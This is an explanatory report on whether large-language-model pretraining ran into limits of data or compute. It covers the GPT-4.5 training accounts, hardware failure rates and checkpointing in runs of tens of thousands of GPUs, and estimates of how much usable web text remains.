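The speakers also said that the main obstacle had changed. Up to and including GPT-4, OpenAI's research had mostly aimed to make good use of scarce compute. One of them said that, starting with GPT-4.5, the company was much more limited by data, at least of some kinds. Weights & Biases quotes a blunter version: "we're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce".

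That can't be true of OpenAI as a whole. When the company launched GPT-4.5 in February, Altman said it was "out of GPUs", the chips used for training and serving, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. The training run had also needed several clusters because no single cluster was big enough. The claim makes more sense if it is only about pretraining. A company may be short of chips to serve its customers and still have too little good text to make full use of the compute for its next big run. By the rule in the first section, ten times the compute requires about 3.2 times the text. If the developer can find only part of that text, the extra compute improves the model less. The qualification about "some kinds of data" also fits, since Bloomberg's sources had specifically blamed a lack of code.

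The proposed remedy was to improve data efficiency, which is how much a model learns from each token. Compute efficiency is how much it learns from each arithmetic operation. A developer can often trade one for the other, for example by training a larger model, which learns more from the same text but needs more arithmetic. One speaker called the transformer, the design underlying the GPT models, "spectacular at making productive use of data", but thought there was a limit to how deep an insight it could gain that way.

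Selsam compared how efficiently models and people learn from language. Weights & Biases report his estimate as a gap of about 100,000 times, while *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* gives 100,000 to 1,000,000 times or more. Neither summary includes a calculation, but a rough one can start from GPT-4's estimated 13 trillion training tokens, which are about 10 trillion words. One hundred-thousandth of that is around 100 million words, which a person who hears and reads 15,000 words a day would reach in 18 years. One millionth would take the same person under two years. A gap of 100,000 times is therefore at least plausible for an educated adult's lifetime of language. The comparison is still loose, because people also learn by seeing and doing things, and no person knows as many facts in as many languages as GPT-4.

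Nobody on the panel expected one discovery to close this gap. Selsam hoped researchers would accumulate small improvements in data efficiency, "10% here 20% there", as they had long done with compute. About twelve gains of 10%, or six or seven of 20%, would make up for the extra text that a tenfold increase in compute requires. Closing a 100,000-fold gap would take more than sixty gains of 20%. These figures optimistically assume that every gain multiplies the others. Even so, they suggest that OpenAI could get past its next shortage of text without approaching human efficiency.

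For the next tenfold step, Tootoonchian most wanted better fault tolerance, so that staff would not have to keep such a run going by hand. He thought the network, for example, should handle its own faults without exposing them to the training software. GPT-4.5 had been at the limit of what his team could keep up with. Asked about a run on ten million chips, the speakers thought one would probably happen, but with the machines only loosely synchronized.

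### Had pretraining stopped working?

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to found a rival company, said at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training* reproduces the passage. He argued that compute keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, while data does not, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that the field had reached "peak data".

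Sutskever was making a prediction about the supply of data, though people often cite it as testimony that larger models had stopped improving. In the same talk, he said that existing data could still take AI further, according to the report reposted by Low (2024).

By November 2025 he was making a broader claim, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an "age of scaling" and that the field was returning to an "age of research", as The Decoder reported. Companies were still scaling up, particularly in reinforcement learning, but more resources no longer guaranteed a leap in quality. He thought another hundredfold increase would make a difference but would not transform what AI could do. He now emphasized a weakness in the models themselves, which "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel, 2025, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age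 of research*). If he is right, the models could still disappoint even if their training loss kept falling as predicted.

When Kantrowitz asked in February 2025 whether the returns from pretraining had begun to tail off, OpenAI's Chen answered, "No, we are seeing the same returns." Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, seemed to disagree a few months later. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, recorded after OpenAI released o3 that April, he said that there was no wall, but that pretraining was "hitting diminishing returns".

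Both can be right about the same model. McGrew explained that a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of its training compute. In symbols,

S = a + b log₁₀ C

where S is some measure of ability, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants. Every tenfold increase in C adds the same amount, b. But if GPT-4's run counts as one unit of compute, the first b takes a run of 10 units and the second takes a run of 100. Chen was talking about the gain per tenfold step, and McGrew about the gain for each additional unit of compute. For McGrew, diminishing returns had been built into pretraining from the start and were no sign that it had broken.

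Chen's "same" needs a qualification, though, because under the scaling law in the first section, each tenfold step lowers the predicted loss by less than the one before. Chen went on to explain that GPT-4.5 matched OpenAI's projections from earlier models, which can be true even if the gains get smaller each time.

McGrew also said that scaling up pretraining is slow. A large run occupies a whole data center for months, and a substantially bigger one requires a new data center, which takes years. Reasoning models could improve much faster. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025, and McGrew said the most interesting difference was that o3 could use tools while it reasoned. OpenAI had wanted this from the start and only needed time to build it. He expected progress in reasoning to slow as well, once developers had made the obvious improvements. Meanwhile, they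 would still pretrain new models, mostly to try designs that cost less to run or handle longer inputs.

That is an argument about where to spend money next. If pretraining had stopped working, a larger run would have improved the model much less than its developer forecast, and more chips would not have helped. If a larger run merely cost more than other methods, developers would postpone it, use the cheaper methods in the meantime, and return to it when they had the machines. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published in October 2025, gives the second explanation, describing "a pause, not a halt". It cites a post by McGrew saying that "pre-training isn't dead".

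The cost of serving a large model has the same effect. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted in December 2024 that Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which beat Opus on several tests. The article also quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which claimed that Claude 3.5 Opus had trained well and scaled "appropriately", and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to help train a better Sonnet. Bloomberg's source had said that the gain was too small for the model's size. Anthropic has not confirmed SemiAnalysis's account, so it is unclear which version is right.

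None of the people quoted here by name said that pretraining had stopped working. Sutskever came closest in 2025, but he mainly complained that lower loss doesn't bring human-like generalisation. Dario Amodei had defended scaling in public while his own company's largest model remained unreleased. The reports that models performed worse than expected for their size all came from anonymous sources, who may have been freer to say so.

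Altman announced in February 2025 that GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model without built-in reasoning. OpenAI would stop selling pretrained models with only light post-training, but it still needed to pretrain, because a reasoning model starts from a pretrained base. Chen told Kantrowitz that a model "can't go in blind and just learn reasoning from scratch". Some readers nonetheless mistook the announcement for the end of pretraining.

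### Motive, hindsight and missing records

These speakers knew things that no outsider could. They are most believable when they admit something awkward, such as starting a training run with known bugs or seeing a two-year wait projected on a tracker, because such admissions don't win a company customers.

Their general optimism deserves less trust. In March 2024 Altman told Korean reporters, in remarks collected by Thompson, that he was confident there were "no limits to the GPT model". He warned that start-ups counting on slow progress towards GPT-5 would be "steamrolled". According to Seetharaman, his researchers were then still building confidence with smaller training runs. Altman also conceded, in a remark that has held up better, that human-written data would run short in the long run and that models would have to learn more from less data. Sutskever has an interest as well, since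 his new company has fewer machines than its rivals and benefits if investors believe that ideas now matter more than scale.

OpenAI's statements about GPT-4.5 also conflict with each other. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet". The technical paper released the same day said that it was "not a frontier model", but Fortune reported that OpenAI deleted the line a few hours later without explanation. Asked why so much time had passed since GPT-4, Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had been "really largely focused" on reasoning. Six weeks later the panel said that GPT-4.5 had taken almost all of OpenAI's effort. The two accounts could describe different months, but Chen's attributes the gap to OpenAI's choice of priorities, while the panel's suggests that the model was very hard to build. OpenAI has not said how much each contributed.

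The panel also spoke with hindsight, after the GPT-4.5 run had led to a release, and most of its stories end with a fix. If OpenAI abandoned an earlier large run, as some reports imply, nobody recorded a discussion of it. The company has published no logs of the GPT-4.5 run, so outsiders can't check when it stopped, how often it restarted, or how much the mid-run changes improved it.

In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published a graph of the prediction error of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi read the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, with the much larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Pretraining improved quickly from GPT-5.3 on. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki attributes the steep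 gains of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI systems automating the research.

If OpenAI had put off the expensive step and come back to it, one would expect a long flat stretch followed by a rapid recovery. That pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining had stopped working for good. But the flat stretch could also contain failed attempts, because the graph leaves out models that OpenAI gave up on. Zvi mentions that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Microsoft's head of AI says that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, so the figures cannot show whether Google or Anthropic went through the same flat years.

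## Hardware faults and unstable training in very large runs

OpenAI's engineers said hardware failed often during the GPT-4.5 run but gave few numbers. Meta, ByteDance and Microsoft have published more about their own runs, including how often machines failed and how much time they lost. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how long faulty machines can delay a run.

### Why one failed chip stops everything

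A frontier model is too big for one GPU, so engineers split it across many. A group of GPUs that holds one complete copy of the model is called a replica. Several replicas train at once on different text. At the end of each step, they add up their gradients, which are corrections to the parameters, and all apply the same total so that the copies stay identical.

If a GPU fails during a step, its part of the sum never arrives and the other GPUs wait. Usually the whole job then stops and every machine goes back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run, so the job loses any work done since then. This happens in small runs too. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes training a 65-billion-parameter model, reports restarting an entire 480-GPU job whenever one GPU failed.

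A slow GPU is harder to find than a broken one, because nothing has crashed. *TrainMover* (2024) cites measurements in which competing programs and network problems slowed training by about 35% on average.

### The Llama 3 log

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the job stopped 466 times during 54 days of pretraining. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to update firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, one every 3.1 hours on average. Later papers often quote a shorter gap. For example, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, which is the 54 days divided by all 466 stops, including the planned ones and those caused by software bugs.

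*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar breakdown for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The table compares the main causes, with percentages calculated from the counts.

| Cause of unexpected stop | Llama 3 405B, 16,384 GPUs | Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
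| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | Not a separate category | 122 (18%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%), with other numerical errors |
| All causes | 419 | 678 |

(The Llama 3 paper prints 30.1% for faulty GPUs and 58.7% for all GPU-related causes, but its own counts give 35% and 64%.)

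Despite a stop every few hours, Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and staff had to intervene substantially only three times in the 54 days.

If 100,000 GPUs failed at the same rate per GPU as in Llama 3's training, a job would stop about every 30 minutes. But the rate varies widely between clusters. According to *TrainMover*, Meta's jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures. At that rate per GPU, Llama 3's training would have stopped every 30 minutes, six times as often as it did. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports a similarly high rate for Meta's older OPT-175B run, which had over 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 GPUs.

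The rate also fell between Meta's two larger jobs, from about 3.8 interruptions per thousand servers per day for Llama 3 (assuming eight GPUs per server) to 2.3 for the later job. Salpekar and colleagues credit earlier work on specific faults and the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs with reducing what had been the most common cause of interruptions. Memory then became the main problem, and a firmware bug made a growing number of storage drives fail. At the later job's rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes.

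### How often to save

Saving a checkpoint takes time, but going too long without one means losing more work at the next failure. Suppose each save stops training for s minutes, the run saves every T minutes, and failures come every M minutes on average. The fraction of time lost is then roughly

s / T + T / (2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost to failures, since on average a failure comes halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

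T = √(2sM)

and a loss of √(2s/M). The table applies this to the Llama 3 failure rate, assuming the same rate per GPU in the larger cluster. It leaves out the time needed to restart.

| GPUs | Time between failures | One-minute saves: best interval | Time lost | One-second saves: best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 10% | 2.5 minutes | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 26% | 1 minute | 3.3% |

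The approximation gets worse as the losses grow, but the main conclusion holds. A developer that makes saving 60 times faster can train on 100,000 GPUs and still lose less time to saving and repeated work than it did on 16,384. Restarting then becomes the larger loss. A ten-minute restart every 30 minutes wastes a third of the time, however fast the saves are.

### Cutting the cost of a failure

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has almost eliminated the pause for saving. Its ByteRobust system copies the state of the run over connections that would otherwise be idle, while the GPUs keep computing. In a test with 16,384 GPUs, a standard method stopped training for 13 seconds per save and ByteRobust for 0.02 seconds. ByteDance can therefore save after every step, so it has to repeat at most about one step of work after a failure. The system keeps backup copies outside the group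 of machines that engineers would remove together after a fault, so removing the group does not remove the backup.

Spare machines shorten the restart. Requesting replacements from its private cloud could take Meta five minutes, so it now keeps some GPUs ready. ByteDance keeps four checked machines in reserve for a job on 1,024 machines, enough for all but the worst 1% of cases. Microsoft trained on racks of 72 GPUs but used only 64 in each, partly to have replacements at hand, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*. That leaves 11% of the GPUs idle, which the usual measures of training efficiency don't count.

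Engineers have to find the faulty machine before they can replace it. *Mycroft* (2025) describes failures in which training halts without an obvious alert and the chips sit idle until someone notices. Ordinary software may not report such a halt for 30 or 60 minutes. Meta's diagnostic tool collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which machine the others are waiting for. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in jobs of hundreds of GPUs, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. ByteDance's ByteRobust may instead remove eight machines when only one or two are faulty, because testing the healthy ones later wastes less GPU time than keeping nearly 10,000 GPUs waiting.

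Staff also stop runs on purpose. Across all of ByteDance's language-model jobs over three months, 17% of incidents were manual restarts to change code or data. On 16,384 GPUs, ByteRobust reduced the wait after a code change from nearly 13 minutes to about one.

Meta's approach for still larger clusters is to restart only the replica that failed. The other replicas pause briefly to determine which replicas are still working, then continue without it. When the repaired replica is ready, it copies the current parameters from a healthy one. It contributes zero to the next sum of gradients but applies the same total as the others, so its state then matches theirs exactly. This approach uses more memory because every replica needs its own full copy of the run's state. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

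Salpekar and colleagues briefly tested this once, on 98,000 GPUs divided into 12 replicas. They estimate that it raises effective training time from 44% to 80%, assuming a failure every 18 minutes. Instead of the whole cluster sitting idle for about 10 of every 18 minutes, it would stop for about 3 minutes and run at eleven-twelfths of capacity for another 7.

Both percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. The 18-minute gap between failures is much shorter than the 50 minutes implied by the team's own 32,000-GPU job. At 50 minutes, ordinary restarts would give 80% and partial restarts about 93%. The 3-minute stall for partial restarts depends on two fixes that the team had not yet tested at full size. The team measured stalls of nearly 5 minutes, which would give about 71% with a failure every 18 minutes. The 44% for ordinary restarts is also too high, because it omits the work lost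 since the last checkpoint.

A gap between failures as short as 18 minutes may be realistic in a cluster's first weeks. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of models trained on a new machine, notes that new clusters are more likely to contain faulty GPUs. OpenAI's engineers saw the failure rate fall as they became more familiar with their cluster.

| Run | GPUs | Share of time spent on useful training |
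|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 16,384 | Over 90% |
| Later recurring job (Meta) | About 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Three-month job (ByteDance) | 9,600 | Up to 97% |
| MAI-Base-1 (Microsoft) | 8,192 | 90%, counting slow running as lost time |
| Short test (Meta) | About 98,000 | 80% estimated with partial restarts, 44% without |

Microsoft's figure is stricter than the others because it counts time when the job kept running, but more slowly than it should have, as lost. Those periods account for 18 of the 51 hours lost. If they counted as useful, the share of useful time would be about 93%.

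These percentages don't measure how fast the chips work while running. Training MAI-Base-1, the base model for Microsoft's reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, used only about 20% of the chips' rated speed. On an earlier version, engineers had raised that share from 16% to 20% by improving the software, which makes training 25% faster. Eliminating every failure and slowdown in the final run would have made it only 11% faster.

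### Training across several buildings

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters. Meta similarly has to spread a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs across several data-center buildings, because it doesn't fit in one. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes the network Meta built to join nearby buildings. A message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. The links between buildings also can't carry all the traffic if every machine sends data at once.

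Meta therefore keeps the GPUs that exchange data most often close together. Each replica in the 98,000-GPU test had 8,192 GPUs in a single building, where they could exchange intermediate results quickly. Only the gradients crossed between the four buildings, and much of that transfer could happen while the GPUs were still computing. The cluster ran as fast as it had without the partial-restart system.

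Connecting so many GPUs takes time. Salpekar and colleagues measured 17 seconds to connect 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds to connect 98,000, using Meta's own software. Si and colleagues report that this software starts a job on 96,000 GPUs up to 11 times faster than Nvidia's standard library. If the two measurements are comparable, the standard library could have taken more than half an hour, and a job using it that failed every 30 minutes would hardly have trained at all.

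Google also uses a form of partial restart, in which training continues automatically with fewer groups of chips after a local failure, according to its Gemini 2.5 report, as quoted by Salpekar and colleagues. Microsoft avoided splitting the training of MAI-Base-1 across sites, partly to keep its network and storage predictable, but the run needed only 8,192 GPUs. Meta's test shows little about joining clusters in different cities because its buildings are close to one another.

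### Silent data corruption

Some faulty chips return a wrong number without crashing, which engineers call silent data corruption. Because the copies of the model add up their gradients, one wrong number can spread to every copy within a training step. Saving checkpoints more often doesn't help if nobody notices the error, since the later checkpoints contain the damage too.

*LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites a Google estimate that silent data corruption, in which hardware produces wrong results without reporting an error, occurred every week or two during Gemini training. The Llama 3 log lists six interruptions from it, about one every nine days. Both figures exclude errors that nobody detected. *LLM-PRISM* adds that the heavy load of training can expose chip defects that factory tests miss.

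These faults take up a disproportionate share of engineers' time. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical trouble to seven servers, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers identified the server holding them and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find a GPU that made errors only with certain types of data. Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches about 70% of such faults in ByteDance's clusters.

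The most direct test for faulty hardware is to run the same calculation twice and compare the results. But two healthy machines can also disagree slightly, because computers round after each addition and the total can depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. Meta's engineers switch off the optimisations that cause these differences, train on the same data on different servers, and look for any server whose result doesn't match. Microsoft made its whole pretraining run exactly repeatable, which slowed training but lets its engineers check after a restart that the repeated steps produce the same loss as before.

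### Jumps in loss and overloaded experts

Even when every chip works, the loss can suddenly rise instead of falling. It often recovers within a few steps, but it may keep rising until the model is useless. Engineers can then restart from an earlier checkpoint and skip the text that seemed to cause the jump, or adjust the settings. Meta began training Llama 3 with batches of 4 million tokens and increased the size in stages to 16 million, because smaller batches early on made training more stable. Meta saw few jumps and never had to intervene to stop the loss from diverging.

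Hardware faults and training problems can produce the same symptoms. In ByteDance's largest jobs over one month, four incidents produced results that were no longer valid numbers. The infrastructure caused three of them and the engineers' code caused one. Illegal memory access, the symptom of OpenAI's torch.sum bug, came from the infrastructure in 21 incidents and from the code in 41. An engineer who sees the loss jump therefore can't tell at first whether the cause is the training text, the settings, the code or a chip.

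Mixture-of-experts models can also have problems with uneven routing. In MAI-Base-1, many layers contain 512 small networks called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to 8 of them. If the router sends too many tokens to the same few experts, the GPUs holding those experts fall behind and the others wait. Experts that receive few tokens also learn less. The developer can cap the number of tokens each expert accepts, but then some tokens skip an expert the router selected. Microsoft used a cap in an earlier version and later removed it.

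Microsoft's engineers traced part of the imbalance to the start of training. Each expert layer follows an attention layer, which lets a token take in information from earlier tokens. An untrained attention layer gives every earlier token about the same weight, so its output is close to an average of the tokens so far. The averages for the 1,000th and 1,001st tokens are almost identical. Adding these averages to the tokens' own representations makes the tokens more alike, so the router sends them to the same experts. The problem gets worse deeper in the model.

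The remedy was to switch the attention layers off at the beginning. In simplified form, an attention layer changes a token's representation x to

x′ = x + g · A(x)

where A(x) is the information gathered from earlier tokens, scaled to a standard size, and g is a set of adjustable gains. Normally g starts above zero. Microsoft's engineers set it to zero, so that x′ equals x and the router sees each token as it is. The layer still learns, because training can change g even when it is zero. After the first update, g moves slightly away from zero and attention begins to contribute, and its influence then grows as it becomes useful.

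In the example Microsoft published, the busiest expert at the start received about four times the average number of tokens without the change and about 1.6 times with it. Microsoft AI also reports that the more even start produced better models in its scaling tests. The final run still had several early jumps in loss, mainly on code, which coincided with badly overloaded experts. The loss recovered each time without intervention.

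### Small tests that mislead

Microsoft AI warns that the apparent benefit of a new design or dataset in small models often shrinks as compute grows. To see whether a gain fades with size, its engineers test each change on increasingly large models and estimate how much more compute the old recipe would need to match the new one.

They learned the value of this when two expensive training runs contradicted their tests on small models. They had prepared two mixtures of training text, one with more science and mathematics and the other about half code. On small models, the science-heavy mixture gave a lower loss on science questions, as expected. They then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, using about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy mixture led at first, but about halfway through, the code-heavy one overtook it on the same science questions.

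The engineers suspect two sources of good scientific text that contained many near-duplicates and little variety. These made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. A small model could still learn from them, but a larger one trained for longer had presumably already learned most of what they contained. The engineers didn't report testing this hypothesis by repeating the run without the two sources.

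It is nonetheless the closest published parallel to Seetharaman's account of Orion, in which it became clear only during a large run that the data was too narrow. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, Microsoft's two test runs together used nearly 90% as much compute as the main pretraining run of MAI-Base-1. A developer training a model ten times the size of GPT-4 would struggle to pay for a similar comparison.

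Meta faces the same difficulty in showing that partial restarts are harmless. Its engineers tested how they affect model quality, using 256 GPUs and models with 3 billion active parameters, and found no noticeable difference in the end. Salpekar and colleagues admit that this result may not hold on the full cluster.

Engineers can find some problems of scale in advance. Before its large cluster was available, Meta simulated 100,000 GPUs on ordinary processors, skipping the real calculations. The simulation showed that the replicas would need nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy, and engineers reduced this to 0.7 seconds. A later test on real GPUs gave the same result. A simulation like this can't reveal faults in the code that runs on the GPUs.

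### A barrier or a cost

Published records suggest that engineering reduces the time lost to hardware failures. Meta's later job used twice as many GPUs as Llama 3 but spent a larger share of its time on useful training. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs that spends 80% of its time on useful training does more than five times as much useful work as 16,384 GPUs at 90%, and even at 44% it would do about three times as much. At 80%, a run that needs 100 days of uninterrupted work takes 125. Such losses can explain weeks of delay, and perhaps months on a new cluster, but they can't explain why a finished model performs poorly.

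Training problems are more dangerous than hardware faults because they can appear late in a run, and more reliable machines can't fix a poor mixture of training text. Meta built its communication software for Llama 4, but reporters still described the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, as delayed.

The published records are also biased towards successful runs. *Salamandra Technical Report* observes that developers have released complete logbooks only "on rare occasions". ByteDance and Meta published their papers to present systems that worked, and Microsoft's account of MAI-Base-1 describes a run that finished without manual changes, after several earlier versions of the model. MAI-Base-1's main pretraining run used only about 30% of GPT-4's estimated compute, again calculated with C ≈ 6ND. The evidence from around 100,000 GPUs comes from one short test in which engineers caused the failure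 themselves. If a developer abandoned a run of that size because the loss kept diverging, the log would be far more informative about the limits of scale, but companies have little reason to publish it.

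## How much text is left, and experiments in training on limited text

OpenAI's engineers said that, starting with GPT-4.5, data limited them more than compute did. A shortage of text would hold back a larger model only if there were too little usable text for the training run and repeated or synthetic text were a poor substitute. Researchers have estimated the supply of text and tested both substitutes, though they ran those tests only on small models.

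### Estimating the stock

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much text is on the web, and later work on limited data often cites it. The figures here come from the 2024 revision. Nobody can count the web directly, so the team used Google's index as a stand-in and estimated its size at about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, hold about 7,000 bytes of plain text on average, and a token takes up about four bytes. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

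Most of that text is not worth training on. From experiments with filtered web text, the team concluded that, after removing duplicates, a developer could use between 10% and 40% of it without much harm to the model. They then multiplied the result by three to five, because a developer can train on the same text several times. Using the middle of each range, they estimated an "effective stock" of roughly 400 trillion tokens from the original 510 trillion. This represents about 100 trillion tokens of good text, used about four times.

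The training sets of notable language models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2010, and the largest typically held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The team combined this trend with a second projection, based on how much compute developers could afford. If the growth continued, a single training run would use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. That run would need about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 2,400 times the estimate for GPT-4. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter as the compute-optimal ratio, this would happen about a year earlier.

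The stock of good text could be anywhere from 13 trillion to 840 trillion tokens. The low figure, which is no more than GPT-4's estimated training set, combines the low end of the raw estimate with the harshest filter. The high figure combines the high end with the mildest filter. Both extremes are unlikely, but even a large error in the stock moves the date when text runs out by only a few years, because demand was more than doubling every year.

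New writing won't close the gap. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 3% a year in web text and a fourfold yearly increase in the compute spent on pretraining. By the rule in the first section, that increase in compute requires twice as much text every year.

### Training sets disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Several developers have since published the size of their training sets. The Chinese company Moonshot AI pretrained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Moonshot then trained the base model on another 15 trillion, including multimodal files, to make Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek used 33 trillion for the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Xiaomi's model card, *MiMo V2.5 Pro*, reports 27 trillion. *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) give smaller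 totals. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for two 2025 models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3. The table shows the combined total where a developer reported training stages separately.

| Model | Year | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 6.1 |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 11.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 |
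| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2 |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 2026 | 27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | About 30.5, not all text |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 |

The token counts are only roughly comparable. Motif's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can put several words in one token, so Motif's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers the company compared. The totals also count repeated text each time the model is trained on it.

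If training sets had kept growing 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the largest would have reached about 58 trillion in 2026. The largest disclosed set is slightly more than half that size. From Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4, the largest disclosed set grew about 1.5 times a year. At that pace, it would reach 400 trillion tokens around 2032, at the late end of the projected range. But this comparison includes only sizes that developers have published. OpenAI and Google did not report the sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and their newer training sets may be much larger than any in the table.

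The smaller sets also don't mean that these developers had run out of text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, which by C ≈ 6ND puts its pretraining at about 10²⁵ FLOP, half the estimate for GPT-4. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run with that much compute would need under 6 trillion tokens, though this is only a rough guide because the rule comes from models that use all their parameters. DeepSeek used nearly six times as many tokens and got a model that is cheaper to serve, so it evidently had text to spare for a run of this size.

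DeepSeek may not have had much text left over. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion tokens, and the same quality filter leaves between 13 and 52 trillion. DeepSeek's 33 trillion falls within that range, although not all of it came from the web. A developer that wants several times as much good text must do its own, larger crawl of the web or find text elsewhere.

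### What shrinks the stock and what enlarges it

Filters remove far more text than any other step. Villalobos and colleagues describe experiments by Marion and others (2023) in which the best model was trained on about 10% of the original web text. Training on the rest seemed no better than repeating the best tenth. Developers also have to remove a growing amount of machine-written text. For V4, DeepSeek filtered out mass-produced and templated pages, partly because training on them can damage a model.

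The estimate of the stock includes every page in Google's index, whether or not a developer may use it. A website's owner can disallow crawling, and a copyright holder can sue or demand payment. These restrictions probably reduce the quality of the text available to developers more than the amount, since publishers of carefully edited text have the most to sell. A licence restores a developer's access, but it adds to the total stock only if the developer could not already read the text.

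Scanned books also add more to the quality of training text than to its volume. A book of 100,000 words has about 125,000 tokens, so ten million such books would come to 1.25 trillion tokens, less than 4% of DeepSeek's training set.

Private text is much more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and similar platforms hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, and messaging apps about the same amount. They call training on it a grave violation of users' privacy, and they expect the text to be of poor quality and split among companies that would not share it. Even if a developer could use all of it, that would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

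In the same estimate, images are worth about 300 trillion tokens and video about 1,350 trillion, which the team considers too little to prevent the shortage. Developers already train on both. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing a modest share of images into pretraining from early on, whereas others add them late. It reports that training on text and images together improved the model's handling of both, but this result doesn't show how much text an image can replace.

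Paying people to write, as OpenAI did for Orion, is too expensive for producing text in bulk. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

The kind of text left may matter more than the total amount. The Information's sources said that OpenAI had used most publicly available text by 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 100 trillion good tokens. But that estimate gives a forum post that passes the filter the same weight as a mathematical proof. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the shortage is acute in mathematics, medicine, high-quality code and languages other than English. A developer could have plenty of text and still lack the code that Bloomberg's sources said Orion needed.

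### Repeating the text

Most developers of early large language models used each text only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested the effect of training on the same text several times. They trained more than 400 models, with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over the data. In one set of runs, they kept the model's size and the total number of tokens it read constant, and varied only the number of unique tokens. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once.

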